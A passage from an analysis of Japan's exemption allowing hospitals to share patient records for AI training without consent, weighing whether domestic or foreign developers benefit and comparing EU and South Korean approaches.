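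The government gave three main replies. First, the transfer rules would still apply. Second, security duties and cooperation between ministries and with foreign authorities would prevent an uncontrolled flow of data abroad. Third, the state would refuse to supply its own data where that would harm the public interest. The second reply depends on how well officials can supervise a company in another country. The third concerns the companion law and does not apply to a private hospital that chooses a foreign partner.

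The government also said it did not envisage a reciprocity rule "at this stage". Under such a rule, a foreign developer could get Japanese records only if its own country gave Japanese developers similar access. Watanabe doesn't say why, but there are some likely reasons. Japan has campaigned for years for data to move freely between countries that trust each other, and a 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States limits both sides' power to block transfers of personal data between businesses. Japan was also courting American technology companies, under what AsiaOne calls US-Japan security ties.

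Reciprocity might not have helped much anyway. American hospitals can already supply patient records without consent once they have removed the identifying details, so American developers could argue that their country met the requirement. Because China restricts exports of health and genetic data, the rule would more probably have shut out Chinese companies, and Japan would still have depended on the United States.

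### Collecting a surcharge abroad

If a foreign company breaks the exemption's terms, the PPC can order it to pay a surcharge, delivering the order through a Japanese consulate. If the company refuses to pay, Japan can seize any assets it has in the country. The government admitted that collecting the money would be hard if the company has no assets there. Courts in one country generally don't collect penalties for another country's regulator.

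European regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from web photographs. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have together fined it more than €90 million since 2022. The company has no office in the EU, and it called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

A regulator has more power over a company that wants customers in the regulator's country. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator found fault with how it handled users' data. The app returned in April, after the company made changes. The PPC would have similar leverage over OpenAI or Google, which have offices and many customers in Japan. It would have very little over an obscure data broker that wanted patients' records but had no plans to sell anything in Japan.

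When the PPC cannot act against the recipient, it may still be able to make a careless hospital pay a surcharge. This gives cautious hospitals a reason to prefer a Japanese developer, or at least a foreign one with a substantial business in Japan.

### Who is better placed

Hospitals' preferences could matter a lot, because the exemption lets them share records but doesn't require them to. A Japanese company can visit the hospital, negotiate in Japanese and avoid the paperwork for transfers abroad. A hospital director worried about newspaper coverage might also find it easier to defend a deal with Fujitsu than one with a laboratory in San Francisco. But some hospitals already keep their records on American cloud services, and a supplier they have used for years may seem less foreign than a start-up they have never heard of.

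Knowing Japanese helps Japanese developers with doctors' notes, which are full of local abbreviations and mix Japanese with English and occasionally German. It helps much less with scans, because a tumour looks much the same in Japan as in the United States.

Foreign laboratories may also gain less because they already have so much data. In experiments with language models, the part of the error that comes from having too little data falls roughly as

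D^(−0.3)

where D is the amount of training data, though the exponent varies between studies. A developer that has one million useful records and gets another million cuts this part of its error by about 19%. One that starts with ten million cuts it by only 3%. The smaller developer catches up a little, even though both received the same records.

A developer that already has many records gains less from new ones only if the new ones resemble the old ones. An American laboratory with ten million American scans has little to gain from Japanese scans, but it may have hardly any Japanese clinical notes. It would start almost from zero with those notes, as most Japanese developers would, but it would have far more computing power and many more engineers to work on them.

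How much that advantage matters depends on the project. A company can train a cancer detector on a few dozen good chips, which many Japanese companies can afford. A model that combines scans, notes and test results from millions of patients needs far more chips. The table gives a rough guess for four kinds of project.

| Project | Who probably gains more | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General language model trained on web pages | Neither gains much | Both could already collect most of the text |
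| Cancer detector trained on scans | Japanese developers | Access to hospitals matters more than computing power |
| Language model adapted to doctors' notes | Hard to say | Japanese developers know the notes, but foreign laboratories have better models to start from |
| Very large model trained on many kinds of medical record | Foreign laboratories | Few Japanese companies could afford to train it |

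Cloud companies and chipmakers earn money whether Japanese or foreign developers gain more. If an Osaka start-up trains its detector on Nvidia chips rented from Microsoft, part of its budget goes to US companies before it has sold anything.

Japan can become less dependent even if foreign developers gain more than Japanese ones. Suppose an American company and a Japanese company both use the exemption to build cancer detectors, and the American one wins 70% of the market. Japan's trade figures may get worse, but hospitals would have a Japanese product to switch to if the American company raised its price or Washington cut off access. If the Japanese company went bankrupt because it could not compete, hospitals would lose that alternative and might rely on the American product more heavily than before.

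### What would settle it

Nobody can observe the exemption's effects until the main part of the law takes effect, which may not be until July 2028. The public notices will then provide some evidence, because they have to name both the provider and the recipient. Someone could use those names to work out which recipients are foreign-owned, including recipients with Japanese names.

The government has said it will count the notices, but it would also need to record ownership and the number of people affected to show whether Japanese or foreign developers gain more. Suppose 80 notices name Japanese recipients that get 10,000 records each, and 20 name foreign-owned recipients that get 200,000 each. Japanese companies would then account for 80% of the notices but only about 17% of the records.

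Results also matter more than data transfers. Medical software that helps diagnose disease generally needs regulatory approval in Japan, so approvals would show whether Japanese developers were bringing more products to market, and hospital purchases would show whether anyone used them. A researcher could compare Japanese developers' progress on products that depend on shared patient records with their progress on AI products that don't, such as tools for writing software. If they improved equally in both, the exemption probably wasn't the cause.

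The fifth premise would be much weaker if foreign-owned recipients got most of the records, if large hospital groups signed exclusive contracts, or if Japanese hospitals replaced domestic products with foreign ones trained on Japanese data. A steady supply of competitive Japanese medical products would support the premise, even if foreign companies also did well.

### What the EU and South Korea are doing

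Other governments that fear dependence on foreign AI have mostly spent money on the problem, though they are also changing their data rules.

| Instrument | Money | Status | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technology sovereignty package | An earlier plan, InvestAI, aims to raise €200 billion | Unveiled in June 2026 | Too early; earlier programmes have added computing capacity |
| EU Digital Omnibus, data protection part | No funding for AI | Proposed in November 2025 | None until it becomes law |
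| South Korea's national model project | About ₩530 billion ($380 million) | Began in 2025, with regular eliminations | Three of the first five teams passed the first review |
| South Korea's rules on pseudonymised data | No funding for developers | In force since 2020 | Companies can do commercial research without consent |

The EU's package, announced the same week as Matsumoto's warning, is meant to strengthen Europe's cloud, AI and semiconductor industries, according to AsiaOne. The European Commission had planned it around two laws, one on cloud computing and AI and one to succeed its 2023 law on chips. Such laws usually take more than a year to get through the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

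The EU launched InvestAI in February 2025. Private investors had promised about three-quarters of its €200 billion, and €20 billion is for "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By late 2025 the EU had also chosen 19 smaller "AI factories", where start-ups and researchers can use public supercomputers. These give European developers computing power they lacked, but the advanced chips still come mostly from Nvidia.

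The Digital Omnibus is closer to the Japanese law. Uga mentions both it and the Trump administration's strong support for AI development when he compares Japan's exemption with developments abroad. The Commission's draft would confirm that developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data. That legal basis requires no consent, but a developer has to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. People could object to the use of their data without giving a reason, which the Japanese exemption does not allow.

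The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that cannot realistically identify anyone from it. A company that received coded scans without the key might then not have to follow the GDPR for those scans. Japan's PPC judges the same transfer from the hospital's position, so the scans remain personal data. Europe's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the Commission's narrower definition.

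For medical records, the better European comparison is the European Health Data Space. This law is already in force, but its main rules on reusing records take effect in March 2029. Developers will apply to a public body for a permit and analyse the records in a secure computing environment. Patients can opt out. A country outside the EU can join the system only if it gives European users access to its own health data on equivalent terms, a kind of condition that Japan declined to impose.

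South Korea has tried to create national champions directly. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, LG, SK Telecom, the games company NC and the start-up Upstage, to build large models from scratch. The ministry offered them chips, data and help with hiring, and planned to eliminate teams until about two remained. It aimed for at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models.

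The ministry eliminated Naver and NC in January 2026. It decided that Naver had broken the requirement to build independently by using a component with parameters that Alibaba had already trained. LG scored highest. A month later the ministry added another start-up, Motif Technologies. Japan's Digital Agency takes a looser view of what counts as domestic, since one of the models it chose for government staff is built on Meta's Llama. South Korea's approach gives it more control over its models, but it also meant dropping one of the country's most experienced developers. Stanford counted five notable South Korean models for 2025, which suggests that South Korea's developers were already ahead of Japan's when the project was starting.

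Since 2020, South Korean companies have been able to use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics and scientific research, including commercial research. If two companies want to combine their records, a government-designated institution must match them. That arrangement would suit projects like the stroke model, which may not fit easily within Japan's exemption. The privacy regulator has also let some developers of self-driving vehicles train on unblurred street video in supervised trials. In 2025, members of parliament introduced bills to let AI developers use original records more widely, but only with the regulator's approval.

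### What easing consent adds

The best argument for treating the exemption as more than another form of industrial support is that money can't replace legal permission. If a government gave a developer 100,000 chips, the developer still couldn't lawfully train on the scans of 200,000 patients without their consent, unless an exception applied. For old records in particular, no budget for letters and phone calls would reach every patient, because many have moved or died.

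Japan could have given that permission in other ways, however. South Korea requires pseudonymisation, the European Health Data Space requires a permit, and Japan's own medical data law sends records through certified operators. None of them requires the developer to get each patient's consent. The Japanese exemption mainly adds convenience. It covers every industry, involves no application, and lets a hospital hand over free-text notes that it can't easily strip of identifying details. This would help a Japanese start-up with few lawyers, but it would also help a foreign laboratory.

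Changing the consent rules also has little effect on whether Japanese or foreign developers gain more. South Korea could exclude a model with Chinese components because it could attach conditions to the subsidies it was giving out. Japan could similarly offer cheap computing power to domestic developers that use the exemption, or pay hospitals to prepare their records for more than one developer, but the amendment does neither.
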